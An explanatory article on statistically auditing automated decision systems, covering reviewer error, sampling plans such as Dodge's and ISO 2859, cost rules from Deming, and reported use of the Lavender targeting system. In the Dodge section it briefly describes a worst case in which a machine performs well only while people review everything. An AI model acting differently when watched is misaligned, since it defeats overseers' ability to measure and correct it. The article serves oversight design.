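Deng tested the rule on three public data sets, each in time order. They cover about six months of e-commerce payments, two days of European card transactions, and bitcoin transactions labelled as licit or illicit. Deng trained the fraud model on the earliest part of each set and reserved the latest part for testing. The data sets contain no real audits, so Deng simulated them by hiding the true labels and revealing a random sample after a delay.

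With no allowance for change, the rule automated 84.4% of the e-commerce payments, 67.4% of the card transactions and 81.3% of the bitcoin transactions. The card result ranged from about 33% to 96% over ten repetitions, depending on which cases the random draw selected. The limit for fraud among approved card payments was only 0.1%, so a single error in the sample could change the result a great deal.

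An audit rate of 10% required the least human review on the e-commerce payments, but the card and bitcoin data sets needed more auditing. At low rates, people still handled nearly every case. With no delay, 20% was the best of the tested rates for both, with total human review of 28.4% for cards and 39.8% for bitcoin. An operator would need to run this comparison on its own data and look at peaks as well as averages. In the main card test, people reviewed 46.0% of transactions on average, but all of them in at least one hour in 20.

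Automation fell sharply when labels arrived late. With a 10% audit of the card transactions, the rule had permission to automate 25.4% of the time when labels were immediate and 2.9% when they took seven hours. On the bitcoin data, with a 20% audit, the automated share fell from 75.3% with no delay to 42.4% with a delay of seven time steps. These losses came from the shortage of usable labels, before any allowance for drift.

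Adding the allowance reduced automation further. An allowance of 1% of the error limit per period reduced the automated share of e-commerce payments from 84.4% to 53.0%, and an allowance of 2.5% reduced it to 5.4%. At 10%, the rule sent every case in all three data sets to people.

Deng then ran a separate stress test on synthetic bank account applications. The plan, fixed in advance, predicted that an allowance of 10% of the limit per month would again send every case to people. Instead, the rule still automated 99.2% of applications, and the test failed in all ten repetitions. The evidence was only about a month old, so the allowance used about 10% of the limit, while the audit results had left 71–91% of it free. On the e-commerce data, an allowance of 10% a day would use 150% of the limit with evidence 15 days old. An operator therefore can't use the same rate of change in every case as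 a signal to stop automating, because its effect depends on the age of the evidence and the margin the audit leaves.

Choosing $L$ is the hardest part. In another simulation, the true error rate was slightly above the limit, so permitting automation was always a mistake. With the correct allowance, the rule made this mistake in at most 4.1% of runs. That rose to as much as 60.6% with half the correct allowance and almost 100% with none. An allowance 50% too high nearly eliminated the mistake, but it also cut the chance of permitting safe automation from 29.5% to 1.2%.

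Past audits were little help in choosing $L$, the assumed limit on how fast the machine can get worse. Deng used them to calculate how much the error rate might have risen from one period to the next, but each period had so few audits that the typical upper bound on the rise was 8 to 16 times the error limit. The operator has more control over the age of the evidence. The allowance is $L$ multiplied by age, so using results that are half as old reduces it as much as halving $L$ would, without assuming that the machine gets worse more slowly.

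## Reviewing the sampled cases accurately

Most of the calculations so far assume that reviewers are always right. But a reviewer may accept a wrong decision, which hides an error, or object to a right one, which adds an error the machine didn't make. How often reviewers make these mistakes depends on what they can see, how rare the machine's errors are and what the operator does when people disagree.

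### Hiding the machine's answer

In a blind review, the reviewer can't see the machine's decision or why the case was selected. This guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because a machine gave it.

Seeing a machine's wrong answer can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These numbers won't carry over to an audit of visa files or payments, but an auditor who sees the machine's answer will probably miss errors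 and underestimate the error rate.

Showing reviewers the machine's reasons doesn't reliably help them judge cases more accurately. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. People also defer more to the machine when its answer is hard to check, but an audit most needs an independent opinion on difficult cases.

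High agreement between people and a machine is weak evidence that the machine is right if the people saw its answer first. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. The system may have been right that often, or the officers may have stopped questioning it.

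To keep a review blind, the operator has to remove the decision, the confidence score and the reason for selection from the file. Mixing the audited cases into the queue of deferred cases also helps, because reviewers then can't tell which is which. Some clues are hard to remove, such as an account history that shows a payment went through. Blind review also takes longer, because the reviewer has to decide the case from scratch.

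After the reviewer records an answer, the software can show the machine's decision and let the reviewer reconsider. This catches some of the reviewer's mistakes, but people will reconsider mainly when they disagree with the machine, so their second answers will tend to move towards its decision. The operator should keep both answers and use the first to estimate the error rate, unless another blind reviewer settles the disagreement.

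### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured it in a working breast screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms in the queue showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, with half showing cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so those seven were visible.

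The six radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. Laboratory experiments that control the setting also find that people miss targets more often when they are rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

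People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they are reluctant to report them, rather than because they lose skill. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't consistently change. Professionals showed no significant advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the combined estimate may be too high.

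In the running example, a week's audit of 900 cases contains about nine errors. Reviewers who miss 30% of them will report about six. If the machine improves, errors become rarer and reviewers may miss a larger share of them, so the audit would exaggerate the improvement.

Reviewers don't always respond to rarity in this way. In *Too Much of the Same*, participants sorted galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth without learning whether their answers were right. They did worse on whichever class was more common, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. They identified smooth galaxies correctly 79% of the time when a tenth of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when nine-tenths were. The lack of feedback may partly explain this, because Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every case.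 Sorting galaxies is also quite different from searching for something hidden. An operator can't assume that results from mammograms or galaxies apply to its own reviewers, so it has to test them.

### Inserting known errors

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how airports test their baggage screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection. The system adds a fake image of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag and tells screeners straight away when they have spotted a fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard have to take further training.

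Inserted cases may also make people better at finding real targets. Becker and colleagues asked students to search for a rare letter among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 participants, adding displays that were certain to contain a target raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. But in an experiment with two possible targets, when every inserted display contained the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. Similarly, inserting only misread invoices may not make reviewers better at noticing forged bank letters.

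Reviewers may also object more often to correct decisions. Chen and Howe compared two uses of the same amount of labour. Either two people searched each image, or one person did and the time saved was used to search extra images that always contained a target. With more realistic images, the extra targets led people to find more of the real targets but also to raise more false alarms, so their ability to tell whether an image contained a target was about the same. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

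In an audit, inserted cases are most useful for measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the operator adds 50 cases with known errors to the 900 it draws each week. After five weeks, it has 250 results, enough to measure a catch rate of about 80% to within five percentage points. The inserted cases should come from confirmed past errors of many kinds, and reviewers shouldn't be able to tell them apart from the other cases. The operator also has to leave them out of the estimated error rate and prevent them from triggering real payments or letters.

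### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

If the operator knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can correct the audit's result. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Let $\theta$ be the true error rate, $q_1$ the share of errors that reviewers catch and $q_0$ the share of correct decisions that they accept. The share of cases to which reviewers object is then

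$$R = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true error rate gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{R + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the machine is wrong on 0.5% of cases, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors but wrongly object to 1% of its correct decisions. In 10,000 audited cases, they would catch 40 of the 50 errors and object to about 100 of the 9,950 correct decisions. They would report an error rate of about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and 71% of their objections would be mistaken. Putting these numbers into the formula recovers the true rate:

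$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.01395 + 0.99 - 1}{0.99 + 0.80 - 1} = 0.005$$

Mistakes like these would also set off the weekly alarm more often. The alarm sounds at 15 errors in 900 cases. If the true error rate were 1%, it would sound in about 4% of weeks with perfect reviewers and about 64% with these reviewers.

When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on how often reviewers object to correct decisions. If they wrongly object to 1% of correct decisions and catch 80% of errors, a reported rate of 1.4% implies a true rate of 0.5%. The same reported rate implies a true rate of 1.1% if they wrongly object to only 0.5% of correct decisions, and almost no errors if they wrongly object to 1.4%. The catch rate matters much less, since lowering it from 80% to 60% only raises the estimate from 0.5% to 0.67%. Measuring a 1% rate of mistaken objections to within a quarter of a percentage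 point would take about 6,100 cases known to be correct. Checking the objections themselves is usually less work.

### Second opinions

The table compares three ways to review 900 cases when the true error rate is 0.5%. It assumes that all reviewers have the abilities in the example above and make their mistakes independently.

| Method | Reviews needed | Reported error rate | Share of objections that are mistaken |
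|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 900 | 1.40% | 71% |
| A second reviewer has to confirm each objection | About 913 | 0.33% | 3% |
| Two reviewers for every case, and a third if they disagree | About 1,819 | 0.48% | 6% |

Having a second reviewer confirm each objection adds only about 13 reviews and removes nearly all the mistaken objections. However, the two reviewers together catch only 64% of the errors, because both have to recognise an error for it to be confirmed. The operator can correct for this by dividing the reported rate by 64%, which gives 0.52%. The inserted errors should go through both stages of review, so that the operator measures the combined catch rate instead of assuming it.

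The last row shows the method Chen and Howe describe at Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian service. It comes closest to the true rate without correction but takes about twice as much work. The two reviewers should work without seeing each other's answers. EDPS notes that reviewers can also work in sequence, with the second checking the first's decision. That leaves time for reflection, but the first answer can sway the second reviewer just as a machine's answer would. Whoever settles a disagreement also shouldn't know which reviewer gave which answer.

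In practice, reviewers' mistakes are not fully independent. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which two people tended to miss the same targets. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but miss hard-to-see ones more consistently. A second reviewer will therefore catch errors that the first missed through inattention more reliably than errors that are hard for anyone to see. If both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, reviewing every case twice still catches only 80% of errors.

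Rechecking the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine is a slow way to find missed errors. In the example, only about 0.1% of those cases contain an error, so the operator would have to recheck about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The operator can estimate how many errors the reviewers miss much more quickly by inserting errors into the cases they review.

### Cases with no single right answer

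Sometimes reviewers disagree because the question has more than one reasonable answer. Two trained scorers may give the same exam essay different marks, and EDPS points out that what counts as toxic language can vary with the community it affects. EDPS recommends giving reviewers criteria for judging such decisions, which reduces disagreement but rarely removes it.

The operator can compare how often the machine disagrees with reviewers to how often reviewers disagree with each other. If two blind reviewers disagree on 8% of posts, and the machine disagrees with each of them on 9%, the machine disagrees with them only slightly more often than they disagree with each other, so it would be wrong to report a 9% error rate. The operator could also have three people review each post and count a clear error only if all three reject the machine's decision. If they split, the operator would report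 the case as disputed, because a majority verdict would hide how many cases were close.

This comparison only works if reviewers judge each case without seeing the machine's decision. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a language model's labels for the emotions in 40 texts, without formal definitions of the emotions. They agreed with the model 70–80% of the time, and with each other about as often. But both had seen the model's labels, which may have raised both rates of agreement. The study tried a blind version, then returned to showing the labels for another 160 texts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions swayed crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but left open whether experts would be swayed less.

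### Letting a second model do most of the reviewing

A second model can review all 90,000 automated cases while people review a random 900 of them. The model's verdicts alone would give a biased error rate, but the human answers can be used to estimate and correct the bias. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea in a monitor they tested on noisy images.

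Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for a version called PPI++:

$$\hat\theta = H + \lambda\,(F_{\text{rest}} - F_{\text{audit}})$$

Here $H$ is the share of audited cases in which people find an error. $F_{\text{audit}}$ is the share of those cases that the second model flags as wrong, and $F_{\text{rest}}$ is the share it flags among cases people didn't review. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the model's verdicts count. Setting it to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the model out.

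Suppose people find 11 errors in 900 cases, or 1.22%. The second model flags 2.44% of the 900 cases and 2% of the rest, so the random draw probably contained slightly more errors than usual. The formula adjusts for this. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the estimate is $1.22\% + 0.5 \times (2\% - 2.44\%)$, or 1%. The model flags too many cases overall, but it does so in both groups, so the excess cancels out.

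The weight matters a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose the machine is wrong on 1% of cases, and the second model catches 80% of the errors but wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions. The 900 human reviews alone give a margin of error of 0.65 percentage points. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, a weight of 1 raises it to 0.72 points, because the model's false flags add more noise than its correct ones remove. The best weight, about 0.44, reduces it to 0.52 points. That is as precise as about 1,380 human reviews alone, so using the model saves about 480 reviews. If the model wrongly flagged only 0.1% of correct decisions, the result would be as precise as about 3,000 human reviews.

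Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted which answer people had preferred, and the human choices were available for a random tenth of the data. The study's 90% confidence intervals should contain the true preference rate 90% of the time, but for some pairs, intervals based only on a model's predictions never did. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were roughly a third as wide as those from the Rogan–Gladen correction. These preference rates were close to 50%, and the simulations covered rates from 10% to 90%, so the study didn't test the methods on errors as rare as 1%.

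The method also needs enough human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that does not report such estimates with fewer than 15 labelled cases, because with so few, the method can do worse than human labels alone. An audit needs far more, since 15 randomly chosen cases would usually contain no errors when the machine is wrong 1% of the time.

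The second model may also make the same mistakes as the machine it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models repeated 86.5% of one grading model's most confident errors. A second model that caught only the other 13.5%, and wrongly flagged 1% of correct decisions, would be worth about 13 extra human reviews. The overall estimate would still be unbiased, because people review a random sample and their answers correct the model's. But if both models misread the same new invoices, the second model wouldn't help find the problem, and 900 human reviews might include only one or two of the misread invoices. The operator would be worse off if it had cut the human sample because the two models agreed so often.

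The formula treats the human answers as correct, so human mistakes also carry over into the estimate. The operator still needs blind review and confirmation of objections for the human sample.

### When reviewers' standards change

Reviewers can become less accurate within a single day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.74% of normal mammograms in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The paper also found nine people labelling simple images who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. Passing a few attention checks therefore doesn't show that a reviewer stayed accurate throughout.

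A small change in how reviewers judge cases can look like a large change in the machine's accuracy. If the machine is consistently wrong on 1% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, the reported error rate is 1.8% when reviewers mistakenly object to 1% of correct decisions, and 2.8% when they object to 2%. The operator can limit the effect of reviewer fatigue by presenting cases in random order and spreading the audit across the day, so that tired reviewers don't always get the same kind of case.

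Reviewers' standards can also shift over months. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items they would previously have left out. This is called prevalence-induced concept change. When people received feedback, they became stricter about what belonged in the category. If a machine makes fewer serious errors each month, its reviewers might therefore start to object to trivial faults, and the reported error rate would stay level despite the improvement.

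The operator can detect such a shift by inserting old cases with agreed answers, as Li did to detect changes in an AI reviewer. To compare two periods directly, the operator can take random samples from both, remove the dates, shuffle the cases together and give them to the same reviewers. If reviewers originally found errors in 1% of January's cases and now find them in 2%, the reviewers are judging differently, because the January decisions are the same. The same comparison is useful after a change in the written rules, which can immediately raise or lower the reported error rate.

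## Deciding when to continue, tighten or stop automation

Once an operator can trust its audit results, it has to decide how to act on them. It can keep the machine running as it is, review more of the machine's cases, stop using it for some or all decisions, or re-examine decisions the machine has already made.

### Choosing the response before the results

The operator should write down how it will respond to each possible result before it sees any. Stopping the machine puts a large and immediate burden on the operator. In the running example, it would send 90,000 more cases a week to people who normally decide 10,000. The harm from continuing falls mostly on other people, and often later. An operator who waits for an alarm before choosing a response will therefore be tempted to blame an unusual week or ask for another sample.

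Requiring another sample to confirm an alarm makes the operator less likely to act. The weekly audit of 900 cases has a 79% chance of reaching its alarm level of 15 errors when the machine is wrong 2% of the time. If the operator answers every alarm by drawing another 900 cases, and acts only if they also reach the alarm level, the chance of acting falls to 62%. Requiring a third sample lowers it to 49%. A second sample does no harm if the operator planned it from the start, because the alarm levels can allow for it.

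The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971) that nobody can take part effectively in a quality programme without statistical rules for action. His *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) describes two mistakes that such rules guard against: adjusting a process that would be better left alone, and failing to adjust one that needs it. In the running example, an operator who changed the machine's settings after every audited error would make about nine changes a week, even though the error rate had not risen above its usual 1%. The threshold that Gibbs and colleagues designed does move after every error, but they fixed the size of each step in advance so that the movements balance out over time.

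A machine can make too many errors without triggering an alarm. A steady 1% error rate, for example, will rarely trigger an alarm set to detect 2%, and reducing it probably takes a better model or better data. These errors resemble what Deming called faults of the system, such as poor design, which only management could correct. He estimated from his own experience that such faults caused about 85% of the trouble in factories.

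The written plan should also specify a deadline for acting, the evidence needed to restart the machine, and who may stop it. It needs a rule for missing results, or the operator could avoid an alarm by falling behind on its reviews.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge published a simple plan of this kind in 1943, for factories where items come off a line one at a time. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the plan and its many successors. Applied to automated cases, it has two steps:

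1. Review every case until $i$ cases in a row are correct.
2. Then review only a random fraction $f$ of cases. As soon as a reviewer finds an error, go back to step 1.

Reviewers correct every error they find. If the machine is wrong on a share $p$ of cases, independently from one case to the next, the average lengths of the two steps are

$$u = \frac{1-(1-p)^i}{p(1-p)^i}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{fp}$$

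where $u$ is the number of cases that pass during full review and $v$ is the number that pass during sampling. The share of all cases that people review is then

$$F = \frac{u+fv}{u+v} = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

With $i = 100$ and $f = 5\%$, at an error rate of 1%, full review lasts 173 cases on average and sampling lasts 2,000. People review 100 of those 2,000, so they review 273 of 2,173 cases in total, or about 13%. At an error rate of 5%, full review lasts about 3,360 cases on average and sampling only 400, so people review about 90% of cases.

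The share of cases that are still wrong after the corrections is $p(1-F)$.

| Machine's error rate | Share of cases reviewed | Error rate after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.51% |

The error rate after corrections never goes above about 1.5%, however bad the machine is, because people review more cases when it makes more errors. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. To choose $f$, he set a limit on the chance of missing a sudden deterioration. If the error rate jumps to 3% during the sampling step, checking a random 5% of the next 2,000 cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

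These figures are for reviewers who make no mistakes. If the machine's error rate is 1%, and reviewers catch 80% of errors and wrongly object to 1% of correct decisions, the plan sends 24% of cases to review instead of 13%.

The 1.5% limit also depends on a constant error rate. Hryniewicz gives the limit without that assumption, which is

$$\frac{1-f}{1+if}$$

With the same settings, this comes to 15.8%. The machine would reach that figure only if it were right throughout full review and wrong on every case during sampling. After 100 correct decisions, it would make 20 wrong ones on average, and a reviewer would catch only the last. The other 19 would get through, which is 19 out of every 120 decisions. Hryniewicz cites a description of this pattern as the work of an "evil demon" who knows when the inspector is looking. Ordinary drift doesn't follow this pattern, but a machine that performs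 better when people review everything could come closer to it. A sudden deterioration is more realistic, and the plan handles it well. By a formula that Hryniewicz reports, one jump in the error rate lets through fewer than 18 wrong decisions beyond what the 1.5% limit already allows.

### Making the plan workable

Hryniewicz considers the return to full review after a single error the weakest point of the plan. In the running example, about nine automated cases arrive every minute if they are spread evenly through the week, and each review takes six minutes, so full review would need about 54 people at once. No operator could staff that, because at the normal error rate of 1%, full review would start about 41 times a week and last roughly 20 minutes each time.

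In 1951, Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, changed the rule so that reviewers who find an error continue sampling, and return to full review only if they find another among the next $k$ sampled cases. With $k$ also at 100 and an error rate of 1%, full review would start about 17 times a week instead of 41, and people would review 8% of cases. But the highest possible error rate after corrections would rise from 1.5% to 1.9%. A further version protects against sudden failures by having reviewers check the next four cases after any error, and return to full review if any of them is wrong.

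Other versions reduce the sample further after each long run of correct decisions. If the first level reviews 5% of cases, the next might review 5% of 5%, or one case in 400. This saves work while the machine is accurate, but reviewers take longer to notice if it later gets worse. Hryniewicz also describes a version that uses two CUSUM scores, one for starting full review and one for ending it. In comparisons with the same outgoing quality limit, it switched between sampling and full review much less often than Dodge's plans.

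The plan works best when results arrive within minutes and people can correct a decision before it takes effect. If reviews took two weeks, the system would make 180,000 decisions before the first error led to any change. The plan also suits a small category better than the whole system, since full review of 450 invoices a week takes only 45 hours.

Even full review needs checking, because people often miss rare errors. A continuous sampling standard from ASTM (2021), an American standards body, defines a "checking inspection," in which the supplier samples items its own staff have already inspected in full.

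### Switching rules for regular audits

Many operators will find it easier to judge a whole week's audit at a time. Manufacturers do this with batches under ISO 2859, an international standard for acceptance sampling. According to ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), its switching rules automatically protect the buyer when quality falls and can reward consistently good quality with less inspection. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the rules as follows:

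| Current inspection | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail | Tightened |
| Normal | A score that rises with good results reaches 30 | Reduced |
| Reduced | 1 batch fails | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 batches in a row pass | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 batches fail | Stop inspection |

Stopping inspection means the buyer no longer accepts batches based on a sample. Tightened inspection usually keeps the same sample size but allows fewer errors.

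Suppose the operator treats each week's automated cases as a batch, audits 900 of them, and fails the batch if the audit finds 15 or more errors. If the true error rate rises to 1.5%, a single week has only a 38% chance of failing, but the chance of at least two failures in five weeks is 63%. At the normal error rate of 1%, that chance is about 1.5%. A rule based on two failures in five weeks therefore picks up moderate deterioration that one week's result would probably miss, with few false alarms.

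Tightened inspection might lower the failure level to 13 errors. A machine whose error rate had returned to 1% would then pass five weeks in a row about half the time, and one still at 2% almost never would.

However, the rules are slow to stop a bad machine. At an error rate of 2%, it takes about two and a half weeks to accumulate two failed weeks, and another five and a half to accumulate five more. The machine would make about 7,200 extra wrong decisions in those eight weeks. An operator using these rules should therefore add a higher alarm level that stops automation immediately, such as 25 errors in 900 cases, which would be extremely unlikely at an error rate of 1%.

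The 2026 edition of the ISO standard adds a procedure for skipping inspection of randomly chosen batches once a producer and its product have qualified. Skipping audits after a good run would be riskier for a router, because drift could go unnoticed. The standard's rules also apply separately to each producer and production process. By the same reasoning, the old model's good record shouldn't count toward a new version.

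### Deming's all-or-none rule

Deming thought that sampling was often the wrong choice. If the error rate is stable and known, he argued, the cheapest policy is to inspect everything or nothing. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule, which comes from his book *Out of the Crisis*. Let $k_1$ be the cost of inspecting one item and $k_2$ the cost of dealing with a defective one later. Leaving aside the cost of replacement parts, which is the same either way, inspecting a share $s$ of items costs on average

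$$C = s\,k_1 + (1-s)\,p\,k_2$$

per item. This is a straight line in $s$, so the lowest cost is at one end. If $p$ is below $k_1/k_2$, inspecting nothing is cheapest, and if $p$ is above it, inspecting everything is.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit at 30 cents each. Repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of circuits were defective, so the tests wasted nearly $18 per television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. The break-even rate was 0.05%, and 0.1% of transactions were wrong, so the store should have checked them all.

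Suppose that in the running example a review costs $5 and a wrong decision costs $200, so review breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%. At a 1% error rate, reviewing nothing costs $180,000 a week in wrong decisions, and reviewing everything costs $450,000. A 1% audit costs $4,500 and corrects about nine errors worth $1,800, so counting only those corrections, it costs $2,700 a week more than reviewing nothing.

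The audit can still pay for itself, because the operator doesn't know that the error rate is 1% and will stay there. If it rises to 4%, the wrong decisions cost $720,000 a week, which is $270,000 more than full review. Finding this out one week sooner would pay for about 100 weeks of audits. If such failures happened much less often than once every 100 weeks, the audit would cost more than it saved on these figures.

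SPC for Excel stresses that Deming's "no inspection" still includes enough inspection to know that the supplier's process is stable. Deming also wrote that stability isn't a natural state for a manufacturing process. People achieve it by finding and removing one cause of variation after another, and without it a manufacturer can't rationally predict tomorrow's output. A model may stay the same for months, but its operator has much less control over the cases that arrive.

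The rule also helps decide how to handle a particular category. In the running example, the machine misreads 40% of the 450 invoices in the new layout. Reviewing all 450 costs $2,250 a week and prevents $36,000 in wrong decisions. The right policy for those invoices is full review, even though the overall error rate is well below the break-even point.

### Moving the threshold or withdrawing a category

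If the errors are mostly in cases the machine was less sure about, the operator can raise the confidence threshold. Suppose a higher threshold defers another 9,000 cases a week, which contain 300 of the 900 errors. The remaining 81,000 automated cases then have an error rate of 0.74%. The number of deferred cases nearly doubles, which adds 900 hours of work a week.

The operator can estimate this effect from past audits by counting only the errors above the proposed threshold. One week's audit is too little to choose a threshold from, because only about three of its nine errors would fall between the old and new thresholds. Trying many thresholds on the same results and keeping the best-looking one also tends to make the operator overestimate the benefit, so the operator should check the choice against later audits.

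A small increase in the threshold does not catch errors the machine makes with high confidence. The misread invoices have a confidence of 97%, and a threshold above that would also send a great many correct decisions to people. Withdrawing the category from automation adds much less human review. The operator adds a rule that sends every invoice in the new layout to a person, whatever the machine's confidence, and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

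The operator can withdraw a category of cases from automation only if the router can recognise that category when a case arrives. If the software doesn't record an invoice's layout, for example, the operator may have to withdraw a broader group, such as all invoices from certain suppliers, until the operator can write a more precise rule.

The machine can keep processing the withdrawn invoices while people decide them without seeing its answers. The operator then has a label for every case and can use these to tell when the machine has recovered. If the operator requires 100 correct answers in a row, as in Dodge's plan, a machine repaired to a 1% error rate would qualify after about 173 invoices on average, or less than half a week. A machine still wrong on 5% of invoices would take about seven and a half weeks on average. Because such a machine could still pass by luck, the random audit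 should sample the category heavily after it returns to automation.

If the fault affects every kind of case, the operator may have to stop all automation. Deciding 90,000 cases by hand would take 9,000 hours a week, nine times what people normally spend on deferred cases. The plan therefore needs a workable fallback, such as an earlier version of the model or a slower service that decides urgent cases first.

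### Reopening past decisions

Stopping a fault leaves its earlier mistakes in place, and a 1% audit will have corrected only about one in 100 of them.

Some sampling plans require this backward look. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) proposed versions of Dodge's plan that divide cases into short segments and review one random case from each. In one version, described by Hryniewicz, reviewers who find an error check the rest of its segment before returning to full review. With segments of 20 and a clearance run of 100, this extra check reduces the worst-case error rate after corrections from 15.8% to 8.4%. Much of the harm in that worst case comes from errors just before the one reviewers find.

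For a systematic error, it makes more sense to look for cases with the same cause than for cases nearby in time. If the new invoice layout appeared ten weeks ago, the machine has handled 4,500 invoices with that layout and probably misread about 1,800. Reviewing them all would take 450 hours. The operator can do this only if it has kept the original documents as well as the list of decisions.

The operator may not know when a fault began, for instance if an unidentified update introduced it. The operator can then review ten cases of the affected kind from each earlier week. If the machine was misreading 40% of such cases, a sample of ten has more than a 99% chance of including an error, so a few dozen reviews can show roughly when the fault began. For a fault that affects 2% of cases, the operator would need about 150 reviews for each week sampled to have a 95% chance of finding even one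 error, and searching for the cause is probably a better use of time.

The operator should first reopen the decisions that are still doing serious harm or will soon become impossible to reverse. It should also decide in advance what to do about errors in people's favour. Someone who received a loan by mistake may already have spent it, and taking it back could do more harm than the original error. The operator should still count these cases as errors, even if it lets the decisions stand.

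### Irreversible decisions

Reopening a decision is useless if nobody can reverse its effect. In Deming's formula, an irreversible error has a very large $k_2$. If its harm is a million times the cost of a review, the break-even error rate is one in a million. Showing that the machine was below that rate would take reviews of about three million randomly chosen cases, with no errors found. Few systems could provide that evidence, so the rule favors reviewing every case before the decision takes effect.

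Full review still leaves errors, because reviewers miss some. If a machine decides 90,000 cases a week and gets 1% wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors will still miss 180 a week. If each of these errors could kill somebody, the operator has a strong reason not to use the machine for that kind of decision.

Israel's reported use of Lavender, an AI system, to select people for bombing is an extreme example. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported for the Israel-based +972 Magazine that the army gave sweeping approval to use the system's lists after a random sample of several hundred people showed 90% accuracy. The report relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before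 authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

Ynetnews also describes the random sample and the 90% figure but takes both from the Guardian. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the Ynetnews report isn't independent confirmation.

The Israeli army disputes the account. According to The Washington Times (2024), it denied using AI to pick out militants or to predict who might be one. The army said its information systems are tools for analysts, who have orders to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the army called Lavender simply a database and denied that it was a list of operatives eligible for attack. The army also told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from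 the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully check the reported claims unless the army gives access to its systems.

### What the Lavender sample could establish

If the sample existed as reported and checkers found 40 errors among 400 randomly chosen people, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 7.2% to 13.4%. Applied to all 37,000 people, that rate would mean the system had wrongly marked about 2,700 to 4,900 of them. The sample would therefore have been large enough to show that the system was wrong about thousands of people, and a larger one would only have narrowed the interval.

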